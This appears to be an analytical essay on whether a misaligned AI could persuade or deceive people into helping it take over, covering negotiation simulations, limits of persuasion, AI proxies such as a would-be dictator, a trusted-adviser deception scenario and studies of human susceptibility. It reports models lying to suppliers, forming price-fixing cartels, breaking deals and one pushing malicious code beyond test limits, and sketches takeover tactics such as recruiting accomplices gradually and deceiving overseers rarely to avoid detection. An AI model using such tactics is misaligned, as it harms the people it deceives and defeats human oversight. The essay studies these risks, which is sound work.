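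Andon Labs also runs simulations of the same business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent spends a simulated year buying stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers, some of which try to exploit it. Claude Opus 4.6 told one supplier it was a loyal customer that bought from nobody else, and got 40% off, according to Claude World. It was in fact buying from other suppliers too, and placed only one more order with that one. When agents ran competing machines, it sent rivals to expensive suppliers and sold snacks at a large markup to those that had run short, Futurism reports.

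Newer models have not steadily become more or less honest in bargaining. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier deception in Opus 4.8, which also made less money. Weakness against adversarial agents, rather than honesty, may explain the lower earnings. A post listed on Backlist reports this weakness, citing the model's system card, which is the developer's own report on the model. Deceptive bargaining then returned in Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model invented a cheaper quote from a rival distributor and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

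Lying may not help AI systems much in negotiations. When one AI agent lied and the other didn't in *PieArena*, the liar took only about 3 percentage points more of the surplus. Models lied more often when price was the only issue, probably because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. A technician selling an afternoon's work would likewise find it hard to check an AI's claim that someone else would do it for less.

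### What skill cannot supply

A bargainer needs something to offer. An AI with no money could offer information or work, such as writing good software, which people already pay for. But it would have to earn its budget before spending it, and the people with the rarest skills or the most to lose would charge the most. Better negotiating can't lower the price below the other person's reservation price, the least they would accept.

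The other person also has to believe the offer. In Andon Labs' July 2026 simulation, three models ran competing vending machines and all bought drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026). An agent that broke deals like this would find it harder to make new ones with anyone who knew its record, but it could hide its record by using a false name. The three models emailed one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

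No court will enforce a contract to run an illegal batch, so the technician can keep the money and do nothing if the AI pays first, and he may never be paid if he works first. They could split the job into ten payments of $500 so that neither risks much at a time, but this doesn't work when the plan depends on one act.

Repeated dealings can make promises believable without a court to enforce them. If a supplier earns $100 a month from a client and expects to keep the client for more than five months, keeping the client is worth more than stealing $500 once. An AI's promise to reward someone for helping it take over lacks this protection, because after the takeover the AI might no longer need that person, and nobody else could make it keep the promise.

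The accomplice can break the deal too. If the technician learns that the AI can't easily replace him, he can ask for $50,000 instead of $5,000, or take the money and go to the police. The AI could reduce this risk by not telling him what the batch is for, but then it couldn't offer him a share of whatever the plan achieves.

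## Whether social ability has a ceiling

A much better model might still fail to talk the technician into running the batch, if persuasion can't work much better than it does now. The ceiling on a task is the best result anyone or anything could achieve. A careful child can reach the ceiling in tic-tac-toe, because two players who make no mistakes always draw. In chess, computers play far better than the human champion. The weakness in premise 3 will last if persuasion is more like tic-tac-toe, but it may disappear within a few years if persuasion is more like chess.

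Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls the room for improvement above human performance "headroom". She guesses that the tasks that matter have a lot of it, but she treats this as an open question. She expects little headroom where people already get most of the possible value or where outcomes are chaotic, as with the weather. She expects more where people use inefficient methods or think too slowly. Persuasion seems to have features of both kinds of task.

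### Noise and luck

Some sceptics think social outcomes depend too much on chance for greater skill to help much. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, whereas a politician's success also depends on the economy, rivals and the public mood. Hardly any famous politicians rose to power repeatedly under different political systems, so they may just have suited the circumstances of their time. Sceptics also argue that, beyond a modest level of skill, success in selling comes mainly from finding the right customers and making many attempts. People also resist persuasion when they think it is hostile.

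But skill can be useful even when noise hides it. Suppose one salesperson succeeds on 2% of calls and another on 3%. Over 100 calls, they would average two and three sales, and the weaker one would often be ahead by luck. Over 10,000 calls, they would average 200 and 300, and luck could hardly explain the difference. A politician gets only a few attempts in a lifetime, so political careers are weak evidence about how much skill matters. An AI that talks to millions of people could benefit from an advantage too small to show up in one career. It should also be good at finding the right people and making many attempts, although a person it fails to recruit as an accomplice may report it to the police.

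Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the noise argument is easier to test. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that most of the remaining error in geopolitical forecasting, as in persuasion, is unavoidable, so trained people are already close to the limit. In *the ai superforecasters are here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes forecasting as a test case. If AI reaches the level of the best forecasters and stops, there may be something special about the best human performance. If it keeps improving, Alexander thinks we should expect AI to surpass the best humans at other skills too.

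AI has now reached that level. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters with ten professionals. The AI team was 20.03 points behind in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.26 points behind in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be chance. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a different set of questions, though its human forecasts date from 2024. The AI team's score barely changed between spring and summer 2026, but one season is too short to tell whether AI will stop at this level.

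Even a clear answer would not settle whether persuasion has a ceiling. An election result doesn't depend on who forecasts it, but a persuader has to make a conditional forecast, predicting what someone would do *if* they heard a particular argument. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

### Whether the best humans are near the limit

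Alexander also argues more generally that the best human performance is not the ceiling. He makes the argument in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post on what he learned from working on that scenario of very fast AI progress. If nature prevented anyone from running faster than 15 miles an hour, many athletes would be bunched up at that speed. Instead, Usain Bolt stands out from other runners, and Bill Clinton stands out for charisma. This suggests that the best performance so far depends on how many people have been born, so it would be a strange coincidence if Clinton were also at the limit of what is possible.

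This is a good argument against a hard limit just above the best humans, but returns to greater skill could still diminish quickly. Bolt's 100-metre record is only 0.11 seconds faster than the next-fastest man's best time. A persuader far more skilled than Clinton might likewise win over only a few more people.

AI has already outperformed the best humans in typed conversations about policy, but Clark notes that its lead over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at human length and speed. This fits the idea that there is a limit to what a short message can achieve, however clever its author. But the models of 2026 may just have happened to be about as good as debaters at short messages, and later models may be better.

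An AI could also exceed the human best by combining what different people do well. Alexander suggests that readers who would never have fallen for Steve Jobs think of their favourite writer instead. If 20 great persuaders could each win over a different 3% of the population, an AI that could imitate all of them and choose the right one for each listener would win over 60%. If the same credulous people fall for all 20, the AI would win over only 3%. The argument depends heavily on this overlap, which Alexander doesn't estimate.

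### Learning to change people

A more recent version of Fodor's question about where an AI would get social skills concerns language models, which learn about people mostly by reading. Reading teaches them to predict what someone will say or do, but gives them much less practice at changing what that person does. A model might predict that guilty people will give more to charity without being able to make a particular stranger feel guilty. To get that practice, an AI would need either a huge number of human volunteers or a cheap substitute, such as other AIs imitating people. Anyone who expects the volunteers to cost too much and the substitutes to be unrealistic can therefore expect even very advanced AI to have poor social skills.

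Volunteers may not cost too much, at least for short conversations. At $5 per practice conversation, a million would cost $5 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford. Hackenburg and colleagues got a modest improvement from far fewer conversations. Companies that run chatbots also have records of real conversations, some of which end with the user saying the chatbot changed their mind. A company that earned money when its chatbot sold something would have both the data and a reason to use it.

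An AI would find it much harder to practice the acts that matter most for a takeover. No company can pay a million volunteers to be talked into crimes, and an AI learning to keep someone loyal for a year has to wait a year to find out whether it succeeded. It would have to apply what it learned from easier cases. Alexander expects this to work, because people with good social skills seem to need fewer interactions to learn them, and a superintelligent AI could learn even faster. This is plausible, but so far an assumption about how general intelligence works. A cleverer model also might not need social skill if it knew useful things its listener didn't.

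### What evolution has already done

A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post that argues against a low ceiling, gives an evolutionary reason to expect one. People who could persuade others have long tended to have more children, so evolution has shaped the human mind for persuasion far more than for mathematics. The commenter would therefore expect AI to become superhuman at mathematics long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion. Evolution should also have made people good at resisting persuasion, since those who believed every boastful leader would have done badly.

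Human social ability could be below the ceiling even though evolution shaped it, just as a bicycle is faster than a runner even though evolution shaped running. Natural selection could only improve persuaders with one body, one conversation at a time and a human memory. An AI could remember every earlier exchange and talk to all of someone's colleagues on the same afternoon. Competition between persuaders and listeners also doesn't push either side to the limit of what is possible, because each side only has to be better than its current opponents. Grace expects plenty of room for improvement in contests for this reason.

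People's defences also rely on signs that an AI can easily fake. A thoughtful 600-word reply from a stranger is evidence that the stranger cares, because it takes a person half an hour to write. An AI can write one in seconds. People may learn to ignore this sign, but only from experience, without the help of evolution.

The same commenter admitted that AI's success at legal argument and on a forum where people invite others to change their minds was evidence against the theory. Another reader replied that people on that forum expect careful reasoning, which is different from the hold the cult leader Charles Manson had over his followers. If so, evolution may have left more room for improvement in explaining things than in inspiring devotion.

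### Lenin and the human proxy

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* begins with a friend's view that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". Easy routes to power should be rare because rivals watch for them, just as bargains are rare in an efficient market because somebody has already bought them. The friend added that a computer can be hacked suddenly, whereas people notice something odd and push back. Grace imagines a similar future in which much better advertisements soon meet much better resistance.

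The post replies that people have taken over countries with ordinary human abilities. An AI could therefore choose an ambitious person as its proxy and help them do the same, or back several people and concentrate on whoever made progress. A dictator can order people to build whatever the AI needs, as Stalin ordered them to build the atomic bomb. Once machines could do the work, the AI would no longer need the dictator or his subjects.

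How much a portfolio helps depends on how likely each proxy is to succeed. If 100 proxies each have an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, it is about 1%. Most people who want to rule a country never get close. An AI's proxies also would not be independent, because they might all need the same crisis, and one who confessed could lead the police to the others.

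Lenin is one of the post's examples, and his rise offers some support to both sides. In January 1917, after years of exile, he told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. Within weeks, war and food shortages brought down the tsar without his help, and by November his party had seized the capital. His years of agitation had achieved little until the war created an opportunity, as the noise argument would predict. But many others had the same opportunity. Lenin's own party committee in the capital rejected his programme in April, and he won the party over within a month. The government did resist him, ordering his arrest in July, but he replaced it four months later.

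The post argues that an AI could also fail for years until a crisis came, and that AI might cause the crisis itself by putting people out of work. It adds that dictators are far more likely than other people to have wanted power and planned for it, which suggests that planning works. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most dictators could have planned for power even if such plans rarely succeed. To know how much planning helps, we would also have to count the people who planned just as carefully and failed.

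Lenin was also a proxy of sorts. The German government let him cross Germany by train in April 1917 because it hoped he would take Russia out of the war. He did so the following March, giving up huge territories. When Germany lost the war eight months later, his government cancelled the treaty and soon supported revolutionaries in Berlin. Germany got what it wanted from Lenin while their interests matched, but had no hold over him afterwards. An AI could watch its proxy more closely than German officials could watch Lenin, but once the proxy was a dictator, he would have an army and could order someone to switch the AI off.

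The post suggests that the head of an AI company might be an easier target than a future dictator. These executives already expect good things from AI, and their companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere. The AI would then need to convince only a few people of something they already half believe. One reader asked what an AI would do with this power if it still needed people to run the world. Another answered that it would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the building of robots and take over later.

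### What being cleverer is worth

Grace doubts that greater intelligence reliably beats other advantages. She compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average person today, who can order drinks from across the world. The modern person is more powerful because of what others have discovered and built. Intelligence doesn't seem to give people overwhelming power within a society either. Grace cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and notes that Mensa, the high-IQ society, is not a major force. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also matter, and an AI might have little of any of them.

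Mensa's members aren't trying to take over the world, so the fact that they haven't is weak evidence. They also all have human brains, which may be too similar to show what a much better mind could do. Grace replies that the gap between good and mediocre human performance is often large. In chess, for example, the best and worst players may be about as far apart as an amateur and someone moving pieces at random. But computers have since surpassed every human at chess.

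Grace's argument better supports the claim that influence depends on more than skill. A warning about a disloyal colleague has more effect coming from a trusted adviser than from an anonymous account, even if the words are identical. Grace thinks distrust would hold AI back, because employers can't be sure what an AI values, which gives them a reason to give important jobs to someone else. This disadvantage would shrink if people came to trust AI after years of good results.

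### Trust earned by being useful

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a salesman's pitch is the wrong picture of AI persuasion. Its example is a busy politician whose AI has been right about most things. The politician once ignored the AI's doubts about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI warns that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining the politician. The chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank has published damaging graphs, and voters are sending angry emails. Some of this evidence is real, but the AI has invented or amplified the rest. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives the weakest arguments it can find.

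The AI in the post's story doesn't need to be eloquent, because people have usually benefited from believing it. The post's claim covers only beliefs slightly outside what people normally accept. According to the post, even a very capable AI probably couldn't persuade people that 1 + 1 = 3, and probably wouldn't need to.

The post also answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI slowly. The post points out that the US defense secretary announced in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. The second is that people are too stubborn to believe things against their interests, but an adviser can usually present its request as good for the client. The third is that somebody will expose the lie. The post replies that tobacco executives claimed for years that smoking was safe, though others tried to correct them, and that an AI that summarises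 someone's reading can leave the correction out. A rival AI might expose the lie, but only if it wanted to and could see the relevant information. Even then, the politician might attribute the disagreement to an ordinary mistake.

In the comments, a critic objected that this is not really persuasion. Human technical advisers are often biased too, for instance by exaggerating threats in their own field, and politicians sometimes trust them too much. This causes problems but hasn't destroyed democracies. The critic thought AI advisers would be similar unless events became so confusing that leaders had to leave nearly every decision to them. AI companies would probably also restrict what their models said about the biggest questions, such as whether the models were misaligned.

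The post's author replied that a human adviser has trouble influencing many leaders at once, and that the leaders still do most of the thinking. An AI might advise all of them, summarise their documents and run their offices. The critic then agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to AIs as capable as those discussed in the post, which outperform people at every job that can be done remotely, but still thought it odd to call this persuasion.

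The critic is right about the word. The distinction matters for the bottleneck assumption because deference like this counts against premise 2, and a low ceiling on persuasion would not prevent it. The AI would still need to be able to deceive people when it finally lied, but by then they would have stopped checking its claims.

Soviet history has a human example of this too. Trotsky was one of the revolution's great speakers, while Stalin was a dull one. But Stalin became the party's general secretary in 1922 and gained control of appointments, so officials across the country depended on him for their careers. Lenin, by then seriously ill, dictated a letter urging the party to remove Stalin from the post. The party's leaders heard the letter after Lenin's death but kept Stalin, and by the end of the decade Trotsky was in exile.

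### Limits on a trusted adviser

Noise makes persuasion by talk less reliable, but it could help a dishonest adviser. If good advice sometimes leads to bad results, a client who loses money can't easily tell sabotage from bad luck. The shortage of practice at influencing people isn't much of an obstacle either, because an AI can earn trust by writing good code or making accurate forecasts, which developers can test without recruiting volunteers. People's evolved suspicion of smooth talkers may not protect them from an adviser who doesn't try to charm them.

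Society's ability to adapt limits both kinds of influence. Clients can ask a second AI that has no access to the first one's notes, check a random sample of recommendations, or refuse to let any AI make an irreversible decision alone. One proven betrayal could also damage an AI's influence more than a human adviser's. A dishonest accountant mainly loses their own clients, but if a model advises ten thousand firms and one of them proves that it lied on purpose, the other 9,999 have a reason to stop trusting it.

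Checking everything makes a firm slower than a competitor that doesn't. These defences work best against an AI that lies often, since each lie is another chance to catch it. They would do much less against the adviser who misleads a client only on the hundredth recommendation.

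## Who is influenced by AI, and under what conditions

Susceptibility is how much a given attempt at influence affects a given person under given conditions. For example, a politician who no longer checks an adviser's claims is easier to mislead than one who does, however skilled the adviser is. Most experiments report only the average effect, which can hide the few people who are affected very strongly. An AI looking for accomplices needs those few people, or sometimes the help of one particular person.

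Suppose that 1 in 20 engineers (an invented number) would give in to a certain approach, and that each decides independently. If any one of ten engineers can approve a software update, the chance that at least one would give in is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If only one named engineer can approve it, the chance is 5%. If two named engineers must both approve it, the chance that both would give in is 0.25%. The average engineer is equally hard to influence in all three cases.

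AISI describes a cyber security test in summer 2026 in which a model went beyond what the testers allowed and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A maintainer decides what goes into software that other people may install without reading the code, so one mistake could affect many computers.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI that argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

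In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. In another experiment, the standard GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions and followed the instruction to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Participants in both experiments rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory.

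Very large changes were, however, more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The experiment had no comparison group because earlier research had found almost no average change in people who chatted about something else. But an average near zero can hide large changes in opposite directions, perhaps from careless answers. The AI may therefore not have caused all of the large changes, and the 7% figure may overstate how many people it could recruit.

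Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, they left people on average 5.8 points less confident than they had been at the start. One participant went from 49% to 99% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. But these corrections came immediately, and an accomplice might not hear one until after they had helped.

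In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against them stayed at about 11. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

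This instruction works only if the model follows it, so it offers little protection against an AI that is trying to deceive people for its own ends. The fourth experiment had a similar limit. When told to promote conspiracies, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points, but GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them and lowered belief by 14 points. Developers can evidently make a model that won't spread falsehoods just because a user asks, but this result doesn't show what the model would do if it had its own reason to lie.

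### Advisers with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested AI advisers that hid their aims. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. One adviser tried to help, a second secretly tried to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third did the same but was also given a list of psychological tactics.

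In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time with either manipulative version. The paper gives two figures for the helpful version, 28% and 36%. In the emotional decisions, they switched about 42% of the time with either manipulative version and 13% with the helpful one.

The psychological tactics may have made the AI's manipulation easier to notice without making it more successful. In the financial decisions, 29% of people who dealt with the version using these tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% of those who dealt with the simpler manipulative version. Most people found both versions helpful. If an AI used tactics like these to recruit accomplices, it could face more reports to the police without gaining any more recruits.

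Nobody in the experiment stood to lose anything, which may have made people careless and easier to influence. On the other hand, Sabour and colleagues rightly screened out anyone whose health might have made the experiment distressing, which probably removed some of the people who would be easiest for a manipulative AI to influence. Experiments may therefore understate how susceptible the most vulnerable people are.

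Susceptibility also varies by topic. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that in tests by Akbulut and colleagues on more than 10,000 people, AI was least effective at manipulating choices about health. Success in one area did not predict success in another. An AI that can persuade someone to make a bad investment might fail to sell the same person a useless vitamin, so neither result is a good guide to whether it could recruit a laboratory technician.

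### Why people don't argue back

People may resist an AI less than they would resist a person making the same argument. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that it was a person. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

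The reason seems to be that people think an AI can't change its mind. Many participants in pilot studies said that the AI had no real opinions or that its position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it and spent less of the conversation defending their own view.

An AI might therefore do better in some conversations by admitting that it is an AI. But few people care much about when others exercise. If an AI asks someone to break the law, that person has good reasons to object even if the AI will never agree, and can also end the conversation.

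Arguing with an AI doesn't always protect people from its influence. MIT Sloan reports on a study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants questioned a language model's advice about a business case. The harder they challenged the model, the more strongly it defended its original answer. Professional skill may offer little protection to someone who checks an AI's advice only by asking the same AI again.

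### Attachment over four weeks

People who talk to an AI every day may come to want its company. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied this in a trial with AISI, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Some participants discussed personal matters and others discussed politics.

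People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet over the same period, people became sadder about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. About 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it.

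The effects on attachment were modest. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more came to want the AI more and like it less. The warmest version was less effective than a moderately warm one. Four weeks of talking to relationship-seeking AI did not detectably improve people's emotional or social health.

The topic of conversation may matter more for recruiting people than how warm the AI is. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance partly by whether people acted on the AI's advice. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, while a relationship-seeking version of the AI raised it by only 2.7. People also felt comfortable telling every version about themselves, with an average score of 68 out of 100. An AI could use what people told it to choose whom to approach, but the trial didn't test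 whether attached users would do the AI a favor.

Psychologists disagree about whether these bonds are true attachment. Harvard D3 describes Julian De Freitas's argument that users of AI companions show all four standard signs: they stay close to the AI, are distressed when it is unavailable, go to it for comfort, and draw security from it. Some of his evidence comes from a study of only 14 users of Replika, a companion app. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds but no convincing evidence of true attachment or addiction. For a threat model, whether the bond counts as attachment matters less than what people will do to keep it.

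### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports research showing that some users grieve when a company changes their AI companion's personality. Others have campaigned against such changes. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested on social media under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

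Two studies document the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in several languages up to March 2026. Some users valued the relationship they had built up with GPT-4o. Others made the ordinary customer complaints that its replacements were not good enough or that OpenAI had treated them unreasonably.

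In this case, people acted to keep an AI running, which an AI planning a takeover might well want. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional connection can lead its users to oppose its retirement. But the posts only show what users wanted, so they can't establish that GPT-4o was trying to produce a campaign. Posting online also takes little effort, and the users' victory lasted only six months.

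### Romance fraud

Criminals already use text messages to get people to act against their own interests. In a romance-baiting scam, they spend weeks or months befriending or courting someone online, then persuade the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of whom had been trafficked into the work.

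The scammers message large numbers of people, then use the first few conversations to learn about each person's job, family, daily routine and investing experience. They drop people who seem too poor or too hard to manipulate. They move the rest to encrypted apps, where the original platform can't detect the scam, and often let them withdraw small profits before asking for larger sums. As with the adviser who is right 99 times, victims have good experiences to look back on when the scammers ask for more money.

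The interviews show that these romance fraud organisations already use language models widely, for purposes such as translation. Most of their work is sending messages, which AI could take over. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff found targets and built trust, and senior staff then extracted the money. This is good evidence that AI helps with romance fraud, but it doesn't show that an AI has carried out a whole fraud alone.

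Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 22 people exchanged messages with two partners for seven days. Participants thought both partners were human, but one was an AI. They trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% who did what the human asked. With such a small sample, the true gap could be much smaller or larger, and doing a researcher's harmless task is far easier than giving away one's savings. The result suggests that AI can build trust over a week without people realising it is an AI.

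Romance fraud is some of the best evidence against Fodor's doubt that an AI could inspire loyalty through text. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to someone they have never met. But they are unwitting, because they think they are investing for their own benefit, perhaps with a future partner. They might refuse to help the same person commit a crime.

### Doing what a machine says

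There is less evidence about whether people will obey an AI that simply gives them instructions. In a 2016 experiment, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech filled a corridor with artificial smoke, set off a fire alarm and had a robot point the way out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just seen it make mistakes while guiding them to a room.

These people thought they were in danger, had little time to think and had nobody else to ask. The robot's instruction was also plausible, since guiding people out of a building is a sensible job for a robot. A technician who receives an odd order on a quiet afternoon has more time and more reason to question it. An AI could try to recreate the conditions of the fire by inventing an emergency.

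### Why people are less gullible than they seem

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us assume. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. Mercier points out that propaganda and political advertising mostly fail to change minds, and argues that people often hold false beliefs without acting on them. For example, when a rumour spread in 2016 that a pizza restaurant in Washington was hiding a child-abuse ring, one man arrived with a rifle, but most believers took no such action, and some only left bad reviews.

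Costello and colleagues found a similar gap between belief and action. In their fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after a conversation with an AI, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, private belief rose by at least 16 points, but the proportion willing to share a supporting post rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

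People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. Running an illegal batch is a much bigger commitment than sharing a post, so most people who come to believe an AI's story probably still wouldn't run one. The comparison is imperfect because a post can embarrass its author in front of friends, while an accomplice may expect nobody to find out.

Mercier's argument is less reassuring when an AI's story is plausible. Costello and colleagues agree that people generally recognise strong arguments, but point out that nobody can check every fact during a conversation. An AI can make a false claim look strong by inventing convincing evidence. A trusted AI adviser also passes Mercier's test of competence, because its earlier advice was good. Caution should therefore protect people well against a stranger who asks for help with a takeover, but poorly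 against a client who asks them to deliver a parcel.

### What makes someone easier or harder to influence

How much an AI can influence someone depends heavily on what that person already thinks. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people's convictions changed little despite repeated conversations with AI. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure, so their results may overstate how far an AI could move someone with a firm view. A technician who already suspects his employer is hiding something would be easier to recruit than a loyal one.

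Costello and colleagues found that trust in AI was among the strongest predictors of susceptibility to AI persuasion. They measured how much people's belief in a theory differed depending on whether the AI argued for or against it. The difference was about 39 points for the most easily influenced quarter of participants and 17.5 for the least easily influenced quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions, while frequent AI users were harder to move, perhaps because they had seen more of its mistakes. More educated people were slightly more resistant. Age, religion and politics made no reliable difference.

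In the research on societal issues, people were also easier to persuade if they trusted AI, were agreeable and outgoing, or enjoyed thinking hard. The last of these is less surprising if AI persuades mainly by supplying information, since someone who ignores the facts won't be moved by them. But people's characteristics and behavior in the conversations explained only about a third of the variation in opinion change, so an AI that used such traits to choose accomplices would often choose badly.

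High stakes usually make people more careful, but a persuader can raise them gradually. Romance scammers start with friendly messages and small investments, so no single step seems much riskier than the last. An AI could recruit an accomplice the same way, starting with a harmless errand and moving on to increasingly dubious ones. This would take longer, though, and each new request would give the accomplice another chance to become suspicious.

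Repeated contact has mixed effects. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the novelty of the warm versions wore off, but reliance on the AI held up better in personal conversations than in political ones, and the gap between them grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. People who can check what an AI tells them also have more chances over time to catch it in a lie.

People can best check an AI's advice outside their conversation with it. MIT Sloan recommends that companies train staff to verify AI advice independently. This would help a technician who can look up what a batch of chemicals is for, but much less if the AI had also written the records he consulted.

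Another person can notice a problem just by asking why a stranger wants the work done, without checking any facts. AI may be making such conversations less common. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group saw more people in person, and participants described asking others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Most had used AI mainly for productivity, so even ordinary use may replace some conversations with colleagues and friends.

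Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports a British poll from October 2026 in which more than half of the adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family. Romance scammers have to work to keep victims away from people who might warn them. An AI would have to do less of this with a technician who already asks it the questions he used to ask a colleague.

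## What AI influence has achieved outside the laboratory

Participants in persuasion experiments agree to spend several minutes reading what an AI writes. In ordinary life, people usually open a chatbot for a task such as fixing a spreadsheet or planning a meal, and close it when they're done. Even an AI that could win most arguments may therefore have few opportunities to persuade people outside experiments.

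### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group spent eight weeks with a custom chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

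Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert effect is equivalent to one more person in a hundred siding with the AI, and the open effect to 21 more.

The covert chatbot could argue only when a user mentioned the policy, and many people can go for weeks without asking a chatbot about economics. Users who did mention it probably wanted something else, such as help with an essay, and may have skimmed past the argument. In the open conversation, the AI had users' attention and could stay on the subject. Timing may also explain some of the gap, since the effect of an argument made in the first week had almost two months to fade.

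The small average may also reflect a large effect on a few users. The average of 0.034 is about 9% of 0.36, so it would be the same if one user in eleven had the equivalent of a full open conversation and the rest never mentioned the policy. In that case, the chatbot would still have been very persuasive with users when the policy came up.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open debate. Their argument is convincing for elections, where a campaign has to persuade huge numbers of people on subjects they seldom discuss. It is less reassuring about whether an AI could recruit accomplices, because the chatbot argued about a public policy and never asked anyone for a favor. The chatbot also had only eight weeks, while some people will use the same assistant for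 years.

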